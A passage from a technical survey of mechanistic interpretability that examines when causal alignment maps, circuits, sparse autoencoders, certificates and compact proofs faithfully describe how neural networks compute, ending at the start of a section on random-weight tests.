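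The proof is a counting argument. The inputs are countable, so the activations that a layer produces on them are too, while the real numbers are uncountable. One can therefore assign each set of activations a different real number in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole input, so the coordinate that supposedly holds only "a is odd" also determines a, b and c.

Swapping this coordinate between two inputs produces a combination of codes that no ordinary run produces. The map must translate this combination back into activations, and we can choose which ones. The combination identifies both inputs, so it determines the algorithm's answer, which here is 0. By the third assumption, some activations make the later layers output 0. Nearby activations do the same, so there are uncountably many to choose from. Only countably many swaps are possible, so we can always pick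 a set of activations that is not yet in use.

The resulting map is a very large lookup table that identifies the two inputs, works out the algorithm's answer and selects activations that produce it. When such maps are allowed, a perfect match shows almost nothing about the network except that it solves the task. It supports functional faithfulness, which comparing outputs would have established anyway, but not mechanistic faithfulness.

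Some of the assumptions can fail. ReLU layers can merge different inputs, although Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random initial weights almost surely keep them distinct. Some language models also can't output certain words, but this seems to be rare. In the construction, a coordinate with finite precision can't hold a separate code for every possible text, though it probably has room for the inputs of a task with only a few thousand.

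The theorem proves only that a map exists. It doesn't show that training can find the map from limited data, or that a map fitted to some inputs will work on others. Sutter and colleagues tested what training can find, using a small network that receives two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. They compared the network with three algorithms:

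- One algorithm first checks each pair for equality, then compares the results. Another checks only the first pair separately. Linear maps matched both algorithms much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, but nonlinear maps matched them almost perfectly at every layer. The apparent evidence about where the network keeps these variables disappeared once the maps became more flexible.
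- The last algorithm copies the first object and does everything else in one step. No map scored much above 50%, although the activations seem to contain the necessary information. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear maps were too small.

Trained maps therefore do not reach the result in the theorem in some cases, but in others they come close enough to be a problem, and they can score highly even on networks with random weights.

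### Many circuits and many algorithms for one network

The same ambiguity affects circuits. For example, a small network can compute whether two bits differ using four hidden units, two that compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and two that compute ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The network outputs 1 if the four units sum to more than 0.5. If we set the units outside a circuit to zero, the circuit still gives the right answer on all four inputs as long as it contains at least one unit from each pair. Nine of the 16 possible subsets of units meet this condition. Four of those have only two units, and agreement in outputs gives no reason to prefer one of these four over the others.

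Interventions can settle some ambiguities of this sort. In a two-unit circuit, the last step could compute "at least one unit is on" or "exactly one unit is on". Both descriptions fit every ordinary input, because the units are never on together. If we take the unit that is on for the input (1, 0) and patch its value into a run on (0, 1), both units are on and the output is 1, which fits only the first description.

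But Méloux and colleagues showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several algorithms can match the same network under intervention, and that one algorithm can match several different parts of a network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes this as a many-to-many relationship between algorithms and circuits. This ambiguity affects both researchers who start from an algorithm and look for it in the network and those who start from a circuit and try to interpret it.

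Sun and Toneva try to avoid the ambiguity by asking whether two networks share an algorithm, without identifying the algorithm. They create variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit. If the two networks work in the same way, a network's activations should be no more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is near 1 if this holds and near 0 if a network's activations are always more similar to those of its own variants.

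The first test of the method used transformers built by hand to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the designs sort the list, and two count. Different sorting designs scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other, but only 0.01 with the counting designs. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 when compared across families, against 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

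These results are encouraging, but the method has to know which components lie outside the circuit, so a mistaken circuit could spoil the comparison. To separate algorithms, the method also relies on counting activations as similar only if a linear function can turn one set into the other. Sun and Toneva count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. With unrestricted maps, the triviality theorem would make all algorithms for a task equivalent in any network large enough to hold them.

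### The subspace illusion

Linear maps can still mislead, even though they can't act as arbitrary lookup tables. Makelov and colleagues (2024) described one way this happens, which they called an interpretability illusion. As Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Parasite Features*, the illusion combines two directions in the activations. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second affects the output but is dormant, meaning it doesn't vary with the input. Patching along a diagonal between them carries information from the first into the second.

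Consider a network with three hidden units that receives a number x and outputs it unchanged. Units 1 and 3 both hold x, and unit 2 always holds 0. The output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2, so unit 1 has no effect on it. The table shows two ordinary runs and two ways of patching hidden-unit values from the run on x = 5 into the run on x = 1.

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
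| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch along the diagonal of units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Patch along the diagonal of units 1 and 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Patching along the diagonal between units 1 and 2 changes the output to exactly 5, so that diagonal appears to carry x to the output. In ordinary runs, however, x reaches the output only through unit 3.

Wu and colleagues replied that such cases are not necessarily unfaithful. The directions that have no effect on later layers form the network's null space, and a genuine representation can lie partly in it. In the last row of the table, for example, the network's activations vary along the diagonal of units 1 and 3 as x changes, and swapping along that diagonal reproduces the run on x = 5 exactly, even though the output does not depend on unit 1.

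Wu and colleagues are right that involvement of the null space doesn't prove an explanation false. But their reply doesn't justify the patch along units 1 and 2, which works only because it activates a unit that is otherwise inactive on every input. Comparing the patched activations with normal ones would show this, since the combination (3, 2, 1) never occurs in an ordinary run.

### Parasite features

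*Parasite Features* describes a related failure that such a comparison might miss, because the direction that controls the output can be one the network normally uses. Suppose an English language model continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". A direction in one layer's activations controls whether the verb is singular or plural. We then add a neuron to that layer that holds −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron is inert because it has no outgoing connections, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original.

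Nevertheless, an alignment map can make it look as if the subject's gender determines the number of the verb. Suppose that "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" are both at −0.5 on the number direction but differ by 2 on the gender neuron, and that the model chooses "are" at positions above 0 on the number direction. The map uses the diagonal between the gender neuron and the number direction. A swap along this diagonal splits the difference of 2 equally between them, moving the "man" sentence by 1 on each. Its position on the number direction rises to 0.5, so the model chooses "are".

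*Parasite Features* defines the two ingredients as follows:

- A discriminative direction separates inputs by a feature. Every input with the feature has a position above some threshold d on this direction, and every input without it has a position below −d.
- A steering direction controls an output. Whenever the position on this direction is above a threshold s, the network gives the output that the algorithm assigns to inputs with the feature. Whenever it is below −s, the network gives the output for inputs without the feature.

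A map discovers a parasite feature if it uses a discriminative direction to move activations along a steering direction when the two are causally independent. The paper does not formally define "causally independent", but suggests that either of two conditions should usually be enough: the directions concern unrelated properties of the data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number, or moving along the discriminative direction has no effect on the decision that the steering direction controls.

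An invertible linear map can create this link whenever the directions aren't parallel and the inputs are well enough separated. The map takes the difference between two inputs along the discriminative direction, multiplies it by a number k, and adds the result along the steering direction. The same k must work for every pair of inputs.

If one input has the feature and the other doesn't, they differ by more than 2d. The swap has to move the activations past the correct steering threshold from wherever they start. If every input's position on the steering direction is at most m in absolute value, a movement of m + s is always enough, so k should be at least (m + s)/(2d). If both inputs have the feature, or both lack it, the swap must not move the activations past a threshold. Let w be the largest difference between two such inputs, and let g be the smallest distance from any input to a steering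 threshold. Then k must be below g/w.

A suitable k exists if g/w is greater than (m + s)/2d, which is the paper's condition. For example, if d = 1, s = 1, m = 0.5, g = 0.5 and w = 0.2, any k between 0.75 and 2.5 works.

Rotations are safer because they can't amplify. They move activations along the steering direction by only half the difference between the inputs, as in the gender example. Under the paper's conditions, a rotation works only if d exceeds m + s, so d in the numerical example would have to rise from 1 to above 1.5. Inputs that agree on the feature must also be close together along both directions. These conditions are stricter, but a network can still meet them.

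The theorem for linear maps also requires, and its proof assumes, that the network gives the same answers as the algorithm when nobody intervenes. The gender example fails this condition because swapping "The woman next to the counter" with itself leaves the model's output as "is", while the gender algorithm outputs "are". The example therefore passes only a weaker test, in which swaps between genders must produce the right verb and swaps within a gender must leave the verb unchanged. Anyone who compared the algorithm's ordinary answers with the model's would reject the algorithm, but a parasite is harder to detect if the algorithm's ordinary answers are correct.

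### Evidence from agreement and addition

The paper used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations to test for parasites. Each map rotates the activations and then applies a linear function to two of the new coordinates. The main experiment on the gender task used Pythia-1b, and the maps worked better than rotations alone.

In a repeat on two other models, the score was the natural logarithm of the factor by which a swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best layer scored 2.83 with the more flexible maps and 2.03 with rotations, or factors of about 17 and 8. In GPT2-medium, rotations did just as well as the more flexible maps, with a best score of 2.53 against 2.46. A map for genuine agreement between subject and verb scored 4.3. A large change in the odds doesn't necessarily change which verb the model prefers, but the odds shouldn't change this much if gender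 is irrelevant to the verb.

The addition experiment is more worrying because it involves an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed. The benchmark *MIB* includes the hypothesis that a language model adds two-digit numbers by computing a "carry the one" variable. The carry is 1 in 27 + 64 = 91, because the ones digits add up to more than 9, and 0 in 18 + 11 = 29. Copying the carry from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta that gets over 99% of these additions right, but the slightly more flexible maps succeeded.

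Three results suggest that they had found a parasite:

- The inputs separated by carry along one diagonal of the two coordinates, but the output changed along the perpendicular diagonal. For genuine subject–verb agreement, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own outputs.
- Removing both coordinates from the activations barely affected addition. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after the removal of two random coordinates.
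- The same method could make a swapped carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, instead of 10. It succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps for every amount.

Removal is the weakest evidence, because other components may compensate for a missing one, as they do in GPT-2 small. The result for amounts other than 10 is much stronger evidence. Each amount corresponds to a different algorithm, and all of these algorithms add correctly in normal use but give different answers when the carry is swapped. If one layer can match all of them, high accuracy for the algorithm that changes the answer by 10 is poor evidence that the model uses that algorithm. The model may still represent the carry in some other way, perhaps nonlinearly.

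### Restricting the map

One response to the triviality theorem is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues say their result doesn't arise under this restriction. The restriction also has some appeal of its own, because later layers can easily read information that earlier layers encode linearly. But the parasites in Qwen2-1.5b and Llama arose with only linear maps, and the GPT2-medium result suggests that even allowing only rotations may be too permissive.

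A tighter restriction may also miss real mechanisms. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) cites small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store each symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its place in the sequence in the vector's size, so no linear map can separate the two variables. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model, but that isn't a reason to expect none.

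Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Using only linear maps means assuming in advance how networks encode information, while allowing any map makes the test uninformative. Researchers could trade a map's accuracy against its complexity, but an earlier debate about probes never settled how. In the experiments with Pythia, the scores of linear maps followed the model's ability more closely than those of nonlinear maps did. Sutter and colleagues thought this intuitively favoured linear encoding but couldn't justify the intuition formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task themselves.

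### Requiring generalisation

A lookup table should fail on inputs that it doesn't contain. Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on the indirect-object task, where their nonlinear map scored poorly on test sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training. Testing on new names, topics or sentence forms therefore helps detect maps that memorise, and is stricter than testing on new combinations of familiar words.

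Testing a map on words absent from training does not rule out parasites. *Parasite Features* includes a test on reviews such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", in which a map made the topic control the sentiment. Swapping a food noun for an entertainment noun was supposed to make the word "positive" more likely, and the reverse swap "negative", regardless of the adjectives. Although the test used nouns and adjectives that were absent from training, swaps still made the intended word about 37 times more probable relative to the other. The map generalised because the model does distinguish food from entertainment and has a direction that controls sentiment, even though the connection between them was false.

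Geiger and colleagues want the map to work on new inputs, but they also want the algorithm to help predict what the network itself will do in new circumstances. They cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether language models would answer unfamiliar versions of a task correctly, for example when a question about prices used Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. This is a better test because the researcher predicts behaviour that nobody has intervened on. For the carry variable, one could check whether the additions that Llama gets wrong by exactly 10 are the ones in which the supposed carry has the wrong value. But Llama's accuracy is above 99%, so there would be few errors to study.

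### Requiring native representations

Geiger and colleagues do not treat the triviality theorem as a refutation. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, but they distinguish implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it. They argue that even an irregular map gives a researcher real control over the network, because it specifies which changes will produce which outputs. But a good explanation should also work beyond the cases already observed, and they suggest that this requires variables that correspond to representations native to how the system works.

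They illustrate the difference with a circuit that compares two pairs of objects. The natural algorithm computes whether the first pair is equal (B₁) and whether the second pair is equal (B₂), then answers yes if B₁ and B₂ agree. In the circuit, one unit, D₁, records whether the first pair is equal, but nothing uses it. Another unit, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four objects. A map can still recover B₂ by checking whether D₁ and D₂ agree.

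Suppose both pairs are equal, so D₁ and D₂ are both "yes". To change B₁ to "no" while keeping B₂ at "yes", the map must also change D₂ to "no". The output then changes as the natural algorithm predicts, but only because the map has overwritten the finished answer. Geiger and colleagues still count this as an implementation in their minimal sense, although they recognise the intuition that the circuit doesn't really use the algorithm.

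Their distinction is coherent, but it moves the question of mechanistic faithfulness from implementation to explanation without providing a test for it. "Native" also needs a careful definition. In a real parasite, the network itself produces both the discriminative direction and the steering direction, so both are native in an obvious sense, but the network has no normal causal route from one to the other.

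An experimenter could look for such a route by changing the activations only along the discriminative direction. If the output doesn't change, as with the inert gender neuron, the network probably doesn't use that direction for the task. But the output might also stay the same if the network has backup copies of a genuine variable, so this test can wrongly reject a true explanation. The experimenter would also need tests that change the possible backups too.

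### Fixing the blocks in advance

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, ask the narrower question of which recodings of the activations preserve an existing correct match in which each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own block of coordinates. They prove that a recoding preserves every possible match based on those blocks if and only if it recodes each block separately and then, at most, rearranges the coordinates. The labels that assign coordinates to variables must move with the coordinates.

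Their counterexample uses two bits, x₁ and x₂, each in its own block. It recodes them as y₁, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise, and y₂, which equals x₂. This recoding loses no information, but setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁, so an intervention that set one block to a fixed value now depends on the other block. The map that finds B₂ in the circuit for comparing pairs mixes D₁ and D₂ in the same way, so it falls outside the safe class if each of those units is a block. Some recodings that mix blocks happen to preserve a particular match, but none preserves every match.

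Zaghw and colleagues also tried to transfer interventions between small networks trained separately on the same artificial data. Of ten networks, they kept the four that could reconstruct their inputs accurately. They changed one block in a reference network, translated the change for each of the four, and compared the results with the output the change should have produced. The normalised error was at most 0.012, not much above the networks' ordinary reconstruction error of about 0.008. This suggests that treating a block as a unit is useful in practice, but the networks' design matched how the data were generated, and the researchers used the concepts' known values to find the right blocks.

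For most networks, nobody knows what the blocks are. Treating each neuron as a block would rule out the rotations that researchers need when a network spreads a variable over several neurons. If they instead search for a rotation first and call the resulting directions blocks, the search can introduce a parasite. For example, the diagonal between gender and number could become a block, and the theorem would not reveal this because it assumes the original match is correct.

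## Certificates computed for one circuit or feature set

A certificate covers every input in a stated region, not just the finite number of cases that swap tests check. Researchers have computed certificates for circuits, single attention heads and the features that people read in place of a language model's own activations. A related method turns an explanation of a small network into a proof of the network's accuracy.

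### Proving that a circuit agrees with its network

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input in a given set makes a network produce a forbidden output. Verifiers can settle this exactly for ReLU networks, but the problem is NP-hard, so the time needed can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Most verifiers therefore compute a range for each layer that is certain to contain every value its units can take, then use that range to compute the next layer's. If the final range contains no forbidden output, the proof is complete. If it does contain one, the network may really be able to produce that output, or the range may be too wide.

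A circuit certificate has to compare two networks, and computing a separate output range for each can overstate how much they differ. If the outputs of the model and the circuit both vary from 2 to 5 over a region, the ranges prove only that the outputs differ by at most 3, even when they are equal on every input. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input, and have the verifier bound the difference between the two outputs.

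They define two properties. Let f_G be the full network and f_C(z | α) the circuit's output on input z when the activations outside the circuit have the values α.

- A circuit is input-robust if, for one fixed α and every input z within a distance ε of some chosen example, f_C(z | α) is within δ of f_G(z).
- A circuit is patching-robust if, for each chosen example x, f_C(x | α) is within δ of f_G(x) for every α that the network can produce on inputs in a stated region.

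For example, suppose a model computes 10x₁ + x₂ and a circuit keeps only the first term, with the second patched to zero. If x₂ stays between −0.1 and 0.1 throughout the region, the circuit is input-robust with δ = 0.1. If x₂ can reach 5, the same circuit is input-robust only if δ is at least 5.

Patching-robustness extends resample patching from a few source inputs to every input in a continuous region. The combined network now has two inputs. The circuit runs on x, while the full network runs on any z in the region and supplies the activations outside the circuit. One verifier query can also cover both properties.

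### Four grades of minimality

The whole network always passes these tests, since it agrees with itself, so a certificate is informative only if the circuit is small. To find a small circuit, Hadad and colleagues use a greedy search that starts with the whole network and goes through the components one at a time, for example from the output backwards. The search deletes a component if the verifier can prove that the circuit still passes without it, and keeps it otherwise.

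A circuit can be "small" in several senses, which the paper illustrates with a network of six components and two input bits. The components are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, and v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0. Here ⊕ means XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network outputs the XOR of all six components, which equals x₂ because the duplicates cancel. In this example, a circuit counts as faithful if the XOR of its components equals x₂ on every input.

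| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅, which fails without v₁ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, although v₂ and v₃ can go together |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

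A single greedy pass guarantees only that the search visits a quasi-minimal circuit. Repeating the passes until no single deletion is possible guarantees local minimality but requires many more queries.

One pass is enough for subset-minimality if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never breaks it. The test is not monotonic in the XOR example, because v₁ works alone but v₁ and v₂ together don't. Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring both kinds of robustness makes the test monotonic under two conditions. The patching region must contain the input region, and any mixture of activations from two runs must be one the network can produce. The second condition is demanding. If two units always match, taking one unit's value from each of two runs can give a pair that never occurs.

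When the test is monotonic, blocking sets can also be used to find the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. In the four-unit network that computes whether two bits differ, a circuit needs at least one unit from each of two pairs, so each pair is a blocking set. The smallest selection that includes a member of every blocking set has two units, and it is also the smallest faithful circuit. Finding only some of the blocking sets still gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. In some of the paper's experiments, the greedy circuit matched this limit in size.

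### Certified circuits in image classifiers

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets, with networks from a competition for verifiers. The circuit components were neurons in the network for handwritten digits and convolutional filters in the others. For each dataset, they used the same greedy algorithm to search for 100 circuits with the verifier and another 100 by checking agreement only on sampled inputs. The table shows the results for input-robustness.

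| Dataset | Size, sampled | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Size, certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits held over the region, but the search guarantees that, so the more informative result is that the guarantee made circuits only 2% to 26% larger. The certified searches were slow compared with the sampled searches, which took less than half a second each.

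The results for patching were similar. Only 38% to 58% of circuits found with zero patching and 33% to 63% of those found with mean patching stayed within tolerance over the whole patching region. Certified circuits were about the same size, except on handwritten digits, where they were smaller (17 neurons compared with 19 or 20). Each CIFAR-10 circuit took about 90 minutes.

This is strong evidence that agreement on samples can be fragile. Because the experiments compare only outputs and the networks' real mechanisms are unknown, the results aren't evidence that the certified circuits are closer to those mechanisms.

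### Certifying attention heads

A certificate can also concern something inside the network. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies which word an attention head attends to most. The paper studies two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that belong to the indirect-object circuit and supposedly detect a repeated name. One head attended most to the earlier copy of the name in all 60 sentences tested, and the other did so in 36.

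Zhang and colleagues then let every number in the words' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them) vary by up to 0.0005. The first head's target provably stayed the same for all 60 sentences, while the second head's did so for only one. The researchers say that inspecting single inputs cannot reveal this difference, but the counts of 60 and 36 had already suggested that the second head was less reliable.

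The certified regions are also very small. By the paper's estimate, even a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest single-token replacement, so the certified region around a sentence contains no other sentence. At a radius of 0.002, neither head's behaviour could be certified.

For later layers, the bound is not strictly proved, because the method estimates one error term from samples and multiplies it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. A search for counterexamples in 450 cases found none.

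*Certified Circuits* (2026) certifies a different property, the stability of the search for a circuit. It runs a circuit-discovery algorithm on many randomly altered versions of a dataset, then derives a guarantee, at a chosen confidence level, that a limited number of edits to the dataset would not change which components are in the circuit. This helps address the concern that a circuit depends on a few odd examples. But, as with attributions, stability alone isn't evidence of faithfulness.

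### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders under paraphrase

Much recent interpretability research describes language models in terms of features instead of heads or neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a few features in a large dictionary. A transcoder, like the one in Olah's toy example, reproduces a layer's computation in the same way. Each feature gets a label based on the inputs that activate it, and people read the labels as a description of what the model represents.

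In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether the 20 most active features stay the same when a sentence is paraphrased. The mildest paraphrase replaced one word with a synonym, and the strongest had a language model rewrite the sentence. The table gives the overlap averaged across layers, where overlap is the number of features in both top-20 lists divided by the number in at least one. An overlap of 0.37 means about 11 of the 20 features are the same, and 0.13 means about 5.

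| Model | Replacement | One synonym | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |
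| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 |

These figures are worse than ordinary paraphrases would produce. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for its paraphrases, drew a box around them, and searched the box for the point with the least overlap, which may not correspond to any sentence. In their main example, a request about culturing a sample activates features for cell biology and mould, which might alert a safety auditor. Those features disappear from the top eight at a point inside the box, but the paper doesn't show that they disappear for the actual paraphrase, which replaces "someone" with "somebody".

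The certificates address the separate question of whether the replacement matches the model at all. For a transcoder, the verifier proves that no coordinate of the transcoder's output differs from the original layer's by more than δ anywhere in the box. For a sparse autoencoder, the verifier compares the activations with their reconstruction. Repeated queries find the smallest δ that the verifier can prove, and a search for bad inputs gives a lower bound on the true worst-case difference. Ladner and Althoff used the proof-checking language Lean to check the steps they added to the verifier.

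In GPT-2, the certified gap was typically below 1 for the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 but grew in later layers. The gap found by searching for bad inputs also grew, so the verifier's wide ranges don't fully explain the increase.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. This cut the certified gap by about 90%. The average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, and reconstruction of unaltered sentences became slightly worse.

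The remaining gap was large, with a median of about 50, although the boxes typically allow no coordinate to move more than about 0.7 from its original value. The improvement also depended on the size of the region. When Ladner and Althoff used boxes with a radius of 0.01, the retrained autoencoder's median gap was 30, compared with 11 for the original. With a radius of 0.1, the retrained autoencoder had the smaller gap, at 95 compared with 320.

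Retraining didn't make the list of features stable, either. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value. Only two or three of the top 20 features met this condition. That count is a guaranteed minimum, so more may stay in practice, particularly because the box includes combinations of activations that no paraphrase produces.

Ladner and Althoff attribute the instability mainly to GPT-2 itself, which changes its next-word prediction for 21% of the mildest paraphrases. If the model's computation changes, a faithful list of features should change too. The overlap figures alone therefore can't show that the features are unfaithful. It would help to know how much the features change for the other 79% of these paraphrases, where the prediction stays the same.

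Each certificate also covers only one layer. Certifying the whole model would require proving that every output a layer can produce from its box falls inside the next layer's box. The current boxes are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6.

### Compact proofs

The certificates described so far check an explanation against the model's activations or outputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead ask how much an explanation helps prove that the model performs well.

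"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer and one attention head. The head's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and the head copies what it attends to. The models' average accuracy is 99.92%.

You can prove this accuracy without understanding the model by running it on all 16.8 million inputs. A compact proof uses the explanation to skip most of that work, and assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out lowers the accuracy as much as possible. A false explanation can therefore weaken the bound, for example to "the accuracy is at least 0%", but it can't make the proof false. The strength of the bound for a given length of proof is thus a test of the explanation.

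Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs:

- Checking every input takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy.
- One shorter proof uses the model's division into attention, copying and a direct path from input to output. If the model is right on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must be right on the rest. This takes about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer, and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.
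- A still shorter proof also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number. It takes about 2²¹ operations and proves 70.2%.

The shortest of these proofs uses the fact that some terms barely vary to handle a term's average separately from its variation. Without that step, a proof of about the same length guarantees only 34.9%. Among proofs that treat attention as depending on size alone, the bounds were tighter for models where this was closer to true. The relationship was moderate, accounting for 41% of the variation in the bounds in the group where it was clearest.

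The most convincing case comes from *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024). They trained 100 networks to predict the result of applying two rearrangements of five objects, one after the other. Earlier researchers had offered competing explanations of such networks, and Wu and colleagues proposed a more detailed one, in which each neuron's weights come from a small set of vectors that the rearrangements only shuffle.

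Their proof first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because this network is symmetric, checking one pair of rearrangements is enough to check them all. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. A pair counts as correct if this distance is smaller than the correct answer's lead in the idealised network.

One of the earlier explanations gave an accuracy bound of 0% for every network. The new explanation gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, and computing the bound was about three times faster than checking every pair. The bound was 0% for many of the others, and when Wu and colleagues looked inside those networks, they often found that the weights departed from the explanation. The average bound was 91.7% among the 55 networks without such departures.

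Wu and colleagues also repeated some causal interventions that earlier researchers had used to support the weaker explanation. The results supported that explanation even on a network for which it could not be true, so the compact proof was the better test in this case.

This guarantee tracks faithfulness better than the others considered so far. Choosing a flexible alignment map isn't enough to get a short proof with a strong bound, because the proof has to account for the network's actual weights on every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as assessing an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. Both are necessary, since the exhaustive check gives a perfect bound without any understanding.

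Wu and colleagues say that a weak bound, by contrast, is not strong evidence against an explanation, since the earlier explanation contained correct observations that their proof may have used inefficiently. A weak bound may also reflect a lack of skill in turning an informal explanation into a proof. Because the proved statement is about accuracy, predicting a model's mistakes does not improve an explanation's bound.

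### Where compact proofs break down

Small errors are the main obstacle. If 100 independent errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their sum is usually around 10 in size, but a proof that uses no information about their signs must allow for a sum of 100. In the models that find the largest number, Gross and colleagues could approximate the attention calculation as a whole with little error, but when they approximated each of its matrices separately, the worst-case errors compounded and made the bound useless.

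Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) met a milder version of this problem in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, which studies a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They found that the network's ReLU layer approximates an integral by adding up rectangles, with one neuron per rectangle. The layer's actual error was 3% to 5% of the integral's size, but the compact proof could guarantee only an upper bound of 48% to 70%, because it couldn't account for how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel.

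People also had to write all these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to reconstruct many layers. The error bound for each layer is the previous layer's bound multiplied by the most that the layer can amplify a change, plus any new error. If each layer could amplify changes tenfold, an error could grow ten-thousandfold over four layers.

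For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gives a useful bound for a single layer but not for the whole model. Much of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron. On average, the largest feature accounted for only 30% of the total at a neuron. A training penalty raised this share to 80%, but reconstruction error rose by 20%. The penalty makes the crosscoder easier to use in a proof, but the bound for the full model is still not meaningful.

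### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate for a circuit holds only for its stated region, tolerance and patching scheme. Even a tolerance that looks small can matter. If a model's two highest scores on an input are 0.5 apart, a circuit certified to match each score to within 1 could give a different answer from the model.

A certified circuit also may not be unique, even at the strictest grade of minimality. The four-unit network has four circuits tied for smallest. The six-component XOR example has five subset-minimal circuits, all of which agree perfectly with the network. One reads x₂ directly, while the other four each recover it by combining x₁ with x₁ ⊕ x₂.

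Agreement in outputs also doesn't establish the mechanism. A certificate could prove that two networks agree exactly even if they find the larger of two numbers by different steps. Patching-robustness provides a little more evidence about the mechanism, because it limits how much the components outside a circuit can affect the output. This supports a claim about which components matter, but it doesn't show what they compute.

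Hadad and colleagues expect faster verifiers to extend certificates to larger networks, but faster verifiers may not solve the problem of compounding errors. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up across a network's layers. As one remedy, they suggest estimating what typically happens instead of proving what happens in the worst case. That might work for much larger models, but the result would no longer be a certificate.

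## Tests on networks with random weights

Proofs about large networks fail because small errors compound, but one kind of test works on a network of any size. Researchers destroy what the network learned, for example by replacing its trained weights with random numbers, and check whether the explanation changes. An explanation that stays the same can't have depended on what the network learned. The test doesn't require knowing the correct explanation, and it applies equally to methods with and without proved properties.

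### Randomising weights and labels

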